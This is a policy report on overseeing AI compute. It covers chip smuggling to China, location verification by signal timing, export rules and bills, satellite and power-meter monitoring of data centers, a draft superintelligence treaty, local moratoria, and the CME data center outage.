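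Other estimates are similar, but they add less support than independent estimates would. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of about 140,000. Epoch AI took many of its assumptions about vendors from that study, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk used it as the starting point for an estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents over two years.

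Customs records are a more independent check. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $31,000 a chip, the price implied by the Supermicro case, the gap would be roughly 100,000 chips. Some of these chips may also appear in the known cases, but the records make it hard to argue that smuggling is limited to a few small shipments.

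### Why nobody notices

Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher, told Tavenner that two features of the chip trade help smugglers. The chips come from factories outside the United States, so most never pass through an American port. A chip may also go from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department, relies on trade data, tips, companies' own disclosures and occasional visits to buyers abroad. It has very limited resources for this, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says BIS has no reliable way to know where chips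 go after the first export.

US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered risky, as Reuters reported in August 2025 and Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) recounted. A tracker can expose a smuggling route, but only for a shipment that someone already suspects.

### Timing a signal

Location verification means checking where a chip is after it is sold. The most promising method measures how long the chip takes to answer a message.

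A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key of its own and sends it back, so the server knows which chip has answered. The server also times the exchange. No signal can travel faster than light, and the signal has to go there and back, so:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away:

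300,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Light travels about a third slower in glass fiber, so the limit falls to 1,000 kilometers if the signal went by fiber. That is a reasonable assumption for ordinary internet traffic, but the larger limit holds whatever the signal travels through. The chip is usually much closer than either limit because cables take detours and equipment takes time to respond.

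The same physics drives the trading races between Chicago and New Jersey, where no firm can send a signal faster than light, however much it spends. This limit makes the method useful to a regulator.

Suppose the server is in Singapore, almost 2,000 kilometers from the Chinese island of Hainan and farther from the mainland. Light would need about 13 milliseconds to reach Hainan and return, so a chip that responds in 10 can't be there or on the mainland. A slow response is less informative. If it takes 60 milliseconds, the chip may be 9,000 kilometers away, or it may be across the street on a congested network. Timing can therefore confirm that a chip is near its expected location, but it can't show that a chip is in China. Someone has to investigate late or missing responses.

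Precision depends on having servers close to the chips. Taiwan is about 130 kilometers from the Chinese mainland at the narrowest point, so a chip would have to reply to a server on Taiwan's coast there within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out the mainland. CSET estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not to distinguish between neighboring warehouses.

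Satellite positioning is far more precise than timing. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, prefers timing because it is harder to falsify, and argues that it is precise enough for export controls. The paper also concludes that companies could add location verification fairly cheaply through software alone.

### Inspectors and paperwork

Governments could instead send inspectors, or ask companies to report where their chips are. A report costs almost nothing, but it comes from the company the regulator is trying to check. An inspector can count the chips in a particular room, which no timing signal can do, but the count covers only the day of the visit. Each visit also costs about as much as the last, whereas timing servers can check many more chips once they are running.

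The fullest comparison is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They assessed whether each method is accurate, repeatable and resistant to tampering, and whether it produces evidence that someone else can verify. Only timing and on-site inspections met all four criteria. Video inspections, mailing chips in for inspection, inventory software and satellite positioning were not resistant enough to tampering, and some had other weaknesses.

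The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips each method would find for its cost. On-site inspections weren't more cost-effective than timing in any of them. The result depends on which scenarios the researchers chose, but with that many it is unlikely to depend on a single assumption. The researchers recommend using timing to produce leads and sending inspectors to follow them up.

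Even so, CSET's support is lukewarm. It found the cost feasible but "non-trivial" and warned that the method's serious shortcomings had received too little attention. It expects the method to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but Feldgoise said nobody can know how much smuggling those costs would deter. A small effect might still be worthwhile. Epoch AI's middle estimate of the chips smuggled into China in 2025 alone is 480,000 H100-equivalents. Deterring a tenth of that would keep out 48,000, more than half the capacity of Huawei's large Horinger site.

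CSET's researchers also want one body to know where every chip should be and to report any that aren't there. A chip may change hands several times, and if each owner has to report on it, the record can break at any sale. The researchers want an independent, BIS-certified organization to run the servers, because a chipmaker would otherwise be checking its own customers.

### The Chip Security Act

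Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be software, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. Companies would have to tell Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security when the mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden country, including when they found signs of tampering.

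This flexibility is close to CSET's recommendation that companies try different methods before BIS settles on any. But the deadlines are long. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the original bill gave Commerce 180 days for the basic requirement. If the newer version became law in December 2026, the basic mechanisms could arrive as late as December 2027. Stronger ones might not be compulsory until the end of 2030, because Commerce would have two years to study them and another two to require them. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, which nuclear inspectors can make.

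The bill leaves much to officials' judgment, requiring Commerce to secure chips "to the maximum extent practicable" using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate". Shao (2026), in a New York University law journal, argues that this ambiguity and the lack of enforcement mechanisms could defeat the bill's purpose while harming American chipmakers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, questions whether controls inside chips can substitute for an agency that enforces the law, and whether foreign buyers would keep trusting American technology.

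One supporter, the CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety laws, says companies would hold the location data and contact the government only if they found credible evidence of a problem, so officials would have no live feed. It rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. Leaving the data with companies is in tension with CSET's advice. A single body that knows more about every chip makes smuggling harder, but it also gives foreign customers more reason to worry about who can see the records. The House version would allow but not require Commerce to keep a register of each exported chip's location and user.

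The bill, like the export controls it supports, applies only to chips that leave the United States, so it would not give regulators a register of the majority that stay.

In July 2026, members of Congress moved to add the bill and two other restrictions on China to the annual defense bill. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal, who expected the text within days, Scott's was the last approval the plan needed. None of the measures was law as of December 4.

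### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said to him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarized his account. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when reporters asked it to confirm the story.

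Nvidia's conduct since then supports Foster. On November 30, the company said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's (2026) *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that buy AI chips and rent them out. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and uses signal delays and data that the servers send about themselves to judge whether chips are where they should be. Nvidia will also send inspectors to some sites, according to Udinmwen's (2026) *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

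It is therefore no longer fair to call the basic idea "untested," though neither Foster's account nor Nvidia's announcement shows how well the software would work against people trying to defeat it. Coverage is also small, at 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number Epoch AI thinks smugglers took into China in two years. Nvidia hasn't said when the new requirement will start, and it is running the checks itself, which is the conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid.

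### Chips that China rents

A Chinese company can rent a chip in a Malaysian data center and use it over the internet. A location check won't detect this, because the chip is where the buyer said it would be. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates leave out rented compute because it was generally legal.

BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer received only the results of the computation, and neither the chip nor its software crossed a border. This made sense when export controls were meant to keep objects out of the wrong hands. AI weakened the reasoning, because a developer can rent thousands of chips for three months, train a model, and keep it.

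A new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to avoid existing restrictions. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go to a data center that will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places, such as a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore.

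The threshold for "significant" is a score of 12 million. BIS measures a chip's total processing performance by multiplying the trillions of operations it can do each second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The threshold therefore works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are faster than its H100s, so about 300 of them, or just over four standard racks, match the computing power of 760 H100s. Running at 30% of their theoretical speed for 100 days, 760 H100s would perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of the amount used in a recent leading training run. The rule should therefore affect Chinese customers long before they have rented enough chips to train a leading model in one place.

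*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that data centers that share work over a network count as one data center under the rule. A company that starts serving Chinese customers after it receives the chips also needs a license. Companies that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, but exempts companies with American headquarters.

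The rule controls the chips rather than the rental service, so the United States can use the authority it already has over American technology. It has no direct authority over a Malaysian data center, but it can make the next shipment of chips depend on how the operator behaves. The United States has less power over a company that already has all the chips it needs, at least until the company wants to replace them.

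Parts of the rule may change. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and how the rule combines sites. The firm also thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of past rentals are open to challenge. The AI Overwatch Act, another measure proposed for the defense bill, also covers remote access, so Congress may put similar limits into law.

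### Who is the customer?

A license requirement that depends on what an exporter knows works only if someone checks who is renting the chips. Banks must verify their customers' identities, a practice called "know your customer". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs similar checks for compute, to enforce its existing rules and to learn how companies get around them. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats verifying identity and verifying location as separate problems with different methods. Inspecting what customers do with the chips is harder than verifying who they are.

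Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates them any chips, according to a report in The Information that Faisal describes in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026). Nvidia hasn't published these terms.

Even with a list of names, the neocloud still has to find out who ultimately owns each customer, which can be difficult when the owner is a private company abroad. Each provider also sees only its own customers, so nobody can add up what one Chinese developer rents around the world unless a government collects the records. Nvidia can make demands like these because chips are scarce, and if a neocloud refuses, another buyer will take the chips. Once supply catches up with demand, Nvidia will lose a sale if it turns away a neocloud that refuses.

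## What can a regulator see and enforce at an AI data center?

Location checks and customer lists show where chips are and who rents them, but not what the chips are used for. A government can estimate the computing capacity of a data center from outside. To learn how the operator uses that capacity, the government needs instruments or inspectors on site, or a law requiring the operator to report this.

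### Counting fans

Epoch AI finds data centers through company announcements, news reports and satellite images. In the images, its researchers look for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories rarely have. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

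Cooling equipment is the most useful thing to see from above, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how a unit's capacity depends on details such as the number and diameter of its fans. At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide, and estimated their total capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit gave the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, every three gallons a minute remove 4,396 watts of heat:

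(144,480 ÷ 3) × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. Cooling has to remove heat from power supplies and lights as well as from computers, so its capacity is between the computers' peak power and the whole building's. For companies such as Google, Epoch AI assumes that the whole building's peak power is 1.2 times that of its computers. On that assumption, the computers in Omaha have a peak power between 175 MW (210.5 ÷ 1.2) and 210 MW.

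Turning power into compute means working out which chips are inside. Sometimes the company has said. Otherwise, Epoch AI assumes that the building holds whatever chips its owner was buying about three months before it opened. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, it has six sources on the power of each building, which range from 139 to 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW. Suppose the whole building draws 1.4 times as much as its computers, the usual assumption for owners other than the hyperscalers. Suppose also that it holds the chips found in Nvidia's 72-chip rack, which use up to 1.2 kilowatts each. The servers and network around the chips multiply that by about 1.74, so:

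147 MW ÷ 1.4 = 105 MW for the computers

105 MW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 50,000 chips

Each of these chips has about 2.5 times the capacity of an H100, so one building holds roughly 125,000 H100-equivalents.

When Epoch AI has had a better figure for comparison, its cooling model's estimate has been between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range makes the model look slightly more accurate than it is, because the researchers adjusted the model to fit the same figures. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

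### What satellites miss

Some large AI data centers are hard to assess from images. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips with no obvious fans outside, although Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter. Chinese sites are harder still to assess because researchers lack documents like the permits that many American local governments put online, and so know much less about what a developer plans. Chinese operators also often put a building over the substation, which hides it from view. Estimates of the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site based on images alone spanned a fourfold range.

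Small sites are the hardest to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the smallest data center that outsiders can detect at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. At that size a site needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square meters. At 1 MW, its cooling units resemble those on a hospital or a supermarket, and at 100 kilowatts it fits in a 12-meter container. The 10 MW figure comes from a single test, in which an image classifier found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but an operator can make detection harder for them by trying to hide the site.

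Electricity records are of limited help because a steady 10 MW load could be a data center, a Bitcoin mine, a smelter or a paper mill.

The 10 MW limit is good enough for some purposes. At 30% of their theoretical speed for 100 days, 10,000 H100s would perform:

10,000 × (1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second) × 0.3 × (8.64 million seconds) ≈ 5 × 10^25 FLOP

That is half the compute of a recent leading training run, so satellites should be able to find any single site that could train a leading model in a few months. But it is five times the European Union's threshold, which a site with about 2,000 H100s could reach in the same time using roughly 2 MW. Because newer chips do more computation per watt, the amount of compute that fits in an undetected 10 MW site will grow every year.

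### What the building doesn't reveal

An estimate of a site's capacity sets an upper limit on what a company could have trained there, but the cooling fans look the same whether the chips are training a model, answering users' questions or running small experiments. Epoch AI often can't tell who is using the chips either, because AI companies keep many of their agreements with cloud companies secret.

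Cloud companies know much more. Their billing records show how many chips a customer used, for how long, and how the chips were connected. Ansari considers this information usable for oversight today. However, the records don't cover developers that own their chips, such as Google and Meta.

Existing law mostly relies on developers to report their own training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and requires the model's developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, also relied on companies' own figures, while Britain tests new models by agreement with the companies. In April 2026, Ansari found that none of the three had an independent technical way to check companies' reported figures.

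A training-compute threshold is easy to write into law and exempts most small developers. It has always been a rough proxy for what a model can do, and inference is making it less accurate. A model can do better on a hard problem by working on it for longer, by producing many answers and choosing the best, or by using other software over many steps. None of this changes the model's parameters, so it doesn't count as training.

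In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 if it did enough extra computation for each answer. An ordinary chatbot answer takes about 10^14 FLOP. If a model used a thousand times as much on each hard question, a billion hard questions would take 10^26 FLOP, as much as a leading training run. The EU and US thresholds don't include the computation used to answer questions.

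*Beyond Training* also rates 20 ways to oversee inference. Fifteen build on technology companies already use but depend on the cooperation of whoever is running the model. None is adequate against a technically capable government running a model on its own machines.

### Reading the power supply

To check a company's account of its training, a regulator needs evidence of the work itself. Ansari's earlier study, on hardware, sorted 20 mechanisms by how close they are to practical use.

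| Mechanism | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection, cloud companies' records, rough power monitoring | Usable now |
| Registers of chips, location checks by software | Needs engineering but no new science |
| Counting operations on the chip, cryptographic proof of what a company trained, remote off-switches | Needs research |
| Training runs that can't start until several governments approve | Speculative |

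The mechanisms a treaty between rivals would need most are the least ready. Manufacturers might need 18 months to four years to develop a counter built into the chip, which might then take another four years to spread widely enough to be useful.

Power monitoring has advanced fastest. In April, Ansari found no published study measuring how often it would raise false alarms when used to detect training. Three studies have since begun to fill the gap. One looks for the rhythm of training in the power supply of a whole data center. In each training step, which takes about a second, thousands of chips calculate at high power and then draw less while they exchange results. Inference has no such rhythm because the mix of users' requests keeps changing.

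*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether one meter on a data center's power supply could detect this rhythm. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that operators did not try to hide, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute recordings. A day contains 288 such recordings, so a regulator that judged each one separately would get about three false alarms a day from every site. Judging a whole day's recordings together reduced the rate to one false alarm per thousand days at each site. At that rate, the 99 sites on Epoch AI's list would together produce a false alarm about every ten days.

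The same method detected at least 87% of day-long training runs under the most effective disguise the researchers tried. In small experiments, training with that disguise took between two and almost four times as much compute. These results are encouraging, but the power readings came from a mathematical model of a data center. In a real data center, other equipment whose power use follows a similar rhythm would also cause false detections.

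The other two studies measured a real chip, a single Nvidia H200. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the chip's power cables and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software told training, inference and non-AI work apart 97% of the time, even for AI models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the moment when the chip updates the model's parameters, which never happens in inference. Some attempts to disguise the work lowered the software's success rate. Using the probe also requires physical access, and probably a permanent presence on the site.

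In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the power drawn by permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, rather than teaching software to recognize training. This caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If an operator can interfere with the original recording, however, the monitor may miss training without any sign that something is wrong. Inspectors could test the monitor by running some training of their own, though this would not expose every kind of tampering.

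Inspectors wouldn't need to put a probe on every chip. If 1% of a site's chips were secretly training, a random sample of 300 would very probably include at least one of them:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 300 probes would produce about 34 an hour. That rate is based on a single false alarm, so it isn't reliable, but inspectors would clearly need a quick way to dismiss false alarms.

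*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring data instead of power use. A verifier would keep a digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving the data center, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work accounted for that traffic. This could apply to inference as well as training, whereas the power studies treat inference as the harmless alternative to training. That assumption fits current law, but it will become less sound if more of what makes AI dangerous happens after training.

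### Sixteen chips

The most demanding proposal would put nearly every large group of AI chips under international supervision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects AI much smarter than people to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a hundredth of a recent leading run, and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22 FLOP. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

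Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and one standard Nvidia rack has more than ten times their capacity. Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of its clusters, listing the location of the chips and the number of each type. Inspectors could stay on site permanently, with cameras and instruments to measure power, heat and network traffic. If they couldn't establish what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to turn those chips off.

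Permanent inspection of private premises has precedents in the United States. The government keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and slaughterhouses can't operate unless federal inspectors are present.

The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. At half their theoretical speed, they would perform:

16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

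They would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24. The owner of a small undeclared cluster could therefore avoid monitoring, but would find it impractical to break the ban. Two other proposals from 2025 set much looser limits. According to figures Koopmanschap and Barten collected, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) would require licenses starting at about 50 H100s, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* at about 500. Both would ban only training runs above 10^27 FLOP.

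Finding clusters of 17 chips would be extremely hard. The limit is about 600 times smaller than the smallest site satellites can reliably detect. Scher and colleagues accept that detection gets difficult below 100 chips, and would rely on sales records, compulsory reports, whistleblowers and the police. New chips are easier to track than those already sold because they come from so few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think the owners of about a million H100s' worth of chips already sold would remain untraceable, and that many chips could make more than 60,000 clusters of 16.

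A limit this low would still help cover training spread over the internet. Each participant in the Covenant-72B internet training run needed eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together have slightly more capacity than 16 H100s, so the treaty would have covered every participant. A limit of 10,000 chips would have covered none of them, even though together they did about half as much training as the treaty would allow.

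Better algorithms would make even this limit too high. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop below two within two years to keep covering the same abilities (16 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.8). The draft therefore also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues concede is controversial and normally a bad idea. This would probably be the hardest part to enforce, because a government can't count ideas the way it counts chips.

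The draft is also weak on inference. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. In August 2025, they judged that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to help much in creating superintelligence. That judgment is harder to defend now that AI does a growing share of the research at leading AI companies.

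Some readers will worry more about the treaty working than about it failing, because its registers of chips and AI researchers would be useful to an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. Both this reply and the wider case for the treaty depend on superintelligence coming soon. Whether readers find the treaty's drawbacks easy to accept or absurd will depend on whether they think there is a 10% chance of extinction. Scher and colleagues say the political will for the treaty did not exist in 2025, and suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence between countries.

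### Laws that follow the company

Existing and proposed laws apply mainly to companies and their models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. These powers don't depend on where the provider keeps its chips.

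Three major proposals were before the US Congress on December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to providing inspectors like the treaty's, since it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

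Laws like these still apply when a developer moves its training, just as the SEC's authority would follow the New York Stock Exchange to a new building. But the regulator depends on what the company reports. Physical evidence can help check those reports without any treaty. A company with only 5,000 H100s can't have performed 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, even if the chips ran at full speed. If a company has a million H100s and reports no large training runs, the regulator has good reason to ask what the chips were doing.

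### Bills, water and noise

States, counties and cities have the most direct power over data center buildings because they decide on land use and many of the permits. In 2026, they and their voters used that power against the industry. Voters in 13 states faced at least 50 local ballot measures on data centers, according to a count by the political encyclopedia Ballotpedia cited in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). By November 4, they had voted on 47 and chosen tighter control in 46. These places already had a dispute serious enough to reach the ballot, so the result doesn't measure national opinion. But candidates for governor and Congress who promised to rein in data centers also did well, according to *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (Canary Media, 2026).

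New York had already acted on July 14, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the country's first statewide moratorium on large data centers, according to News 12's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026). The order pauses state environmental permits for up to a year. It applies to data centers above 50 MW that don't yet have their permits, according to The Real Deal's *Hochul orders 1-year ban on large data center construction* (2026). The legislature had passed its own moratorium, but Hochul chose to act by executive order, according to Hughes's *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (2026).

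Several cities have paused development too. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium until June 2027. Boise, Idaho, adopted one on November 10, although nobody had applied to build a very large data center there. In Memphis, home of the largest known AI data center, the council split 6–6 on an 18-month pause, then passed a 135-day pause 7–5. The city's draft law lists concerns such as electricity demand, backup generators, wastewater, traffic, vibration and noise.

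These are reasonable concerns for a city, but they don't include what the chips compute, so they lead to rules that have little to do with overseeing AI. At 1,000 H100s per megawatt, a 49 MW data center, just below New York's limit, could hold enough chips to perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, more than twice the compute of a recent leading training run. Yet a 200 MW site would have to wait under the limit even if it only stored photographs.

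Moratoria can delay AI development or push it into a neighboring state, as New Jersey's tax might have done to the stock exchanges, but they don't affect sites already running. In early December, a stricter New York bill was about to go to Governor Hochul, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026). It would require large data centers to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030, according to *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* (Burns, 2026), but it would not regulate what companies do with their chips.

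### Trading speed for commitments

Governments could also use their control over power and permits to offer faster approval to developers that accept oversight. This is plausible because delay costs about $550 million a year for a 100 MW site. In return, a developer might name the site's main users, admit inspectors, or let a regulator install a tamper-proof power meter of the kind Kimpson and colleagues tested. The meter would cost very little compared with a delay.

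Faster approval gives a government bargaining power only if the developer couldn't get the same speed elsewhere. OpenAI's Abilene site got its first turbine permit within two weeks, so Texas has little delay left to remove there. A slower state that offered to cut a three-year wait to two in exchange for inspections could still lose the project to Texas. The federal government could make an offer that applied in every state, but it doesn't control local zoning or many of the other permits.

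A commitment that covered one building would also be much weaker than one that covered the whole company, since a developer could do its most sensitive training at the site with the fewest conditions. A developer has less reason to keep its promises once it has its permit, so an agreement would need a penalty that still mattered years later, such as losing a permit that the site had to renew.

Residents also want lower electricity bills and less noise, and a town council that can get only a few concessions will ask for those first. New York is well placed to try a broader deal, because it has stopped issuing permits and has up to a year to decide what to ask for when it starts again. So far, it plans instead to protect ratepayers and the environment, secure money for local communities and end a sales tax exemption for very large data centers, according to WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium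 on New Hyperscale Data Centers*.

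## What are the risks of relying on a few places?

A few large sites are easier to oversee than many small ones, but a failure at one of them can affect more people. In November 2025, a cooling fault in an Illinois suburb stopped futures trading around the world. Three months later, Iranian drones knocked out Amazon data centers in the Gulf.

### Ten hours without futures

At 8:41 p.m. Chicago time on Thanksgiving, November 27, CME emailed its customers that it had halted its futures and options markets. The cooling system had failed at the CyrusOne data center in Aurora that houses CME's matching engine, and the temperature inside had passed 38°C (100°F) despite the cold outside (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025, *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb*).

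CyrusOne blamed its staff and contractors, who hadn't followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. CME said the first repair attempts made things worse and caused several chillers to fail, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). The building never lost power. CyrusOne had first told clients about problems at 4:19 that morning, more than 16 hours before the halt, according to Bloomberg Law's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025).

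Trading in gold, oil and US interest rates stopped from Tokyo to London. Investors could still buy and sell US government bonds directly, but one portfolio manager found that market "noticeably thinner and wider" than usual. Most futures and options reopened at 7:30 the next morning, nearly 11 hours after the halt, according to The DESK's *CME Group outage boosts FMX's case, BofA says*. The damage would probably have been worse on a normal working day, when CME's customers trade an average of about 26 million contracts.

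CME chose not to switch to its backup data center near New York, because the information it had pointed to a short outage. CME Group's technical guide, *Disaster Recovery Scenarios*, shows what a switch would have involved. Customers don't have to change any settings, because CME reroutes their connections. But CME offers co-location only in Aurora, so a firm with a server beside the matching engine there would have to reach one in the New York area. By the best fiber route, an order would take about 6.7 milliseconds, roughly a thousand times the typical winning margin in London's trading races. Firms with equipment in New Jersey would have the advantage. Many market makers would probably quote cautiously or not at all, and everyone would have to move back a few hours or days later.

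This makes waiting attractive whenever engineers forecast a quick repair. If switching takes three hours and they expect a repair in two, waiting is the better choice. If they then ask for another two hours, waiting still looks better, and after five such decisions the exchange has waited ten hours. CME kept assuring clients of a fix in the "near term". An exchange could avoid this by committing in advance to switch after a fixed time, whatever the forecast.

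Running both sites all the time would be harder. Exchanges usually keep one matching engine to avoid the cost of connections to several places, according to Insurance Journal's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025). The first-come rule is another obstacle, because two engines 1,300 kilometers apart would have to exchange messages to determine which order came first.

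CyrusOne has since added backup cooling and changed its cold-weather procedures. But *CME's Duffy addresses outages as exchanges push toward 24/7 trading* (WatersTechnology, 2026) reports that CME had two more major outages, on January 27 and February 25, 2026. According to CME Group, CME's move to Google's cloud will keep the old arrangement, with a distant backup in Dallas that has been open for testing since June 2026.

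### Why shares kept trading in 2015

On July 8, 2015, the New York Stock Exchange suspended all trading for 3 hours and 38 minutes. Investors used other exchanges instead. The SEC's chair said that day that NYSE-listed shares "continue to trade normally" there (White's *Statement on NYSE*), and the SEC (2016) later found that total trading in them was well within the normal range for that year.

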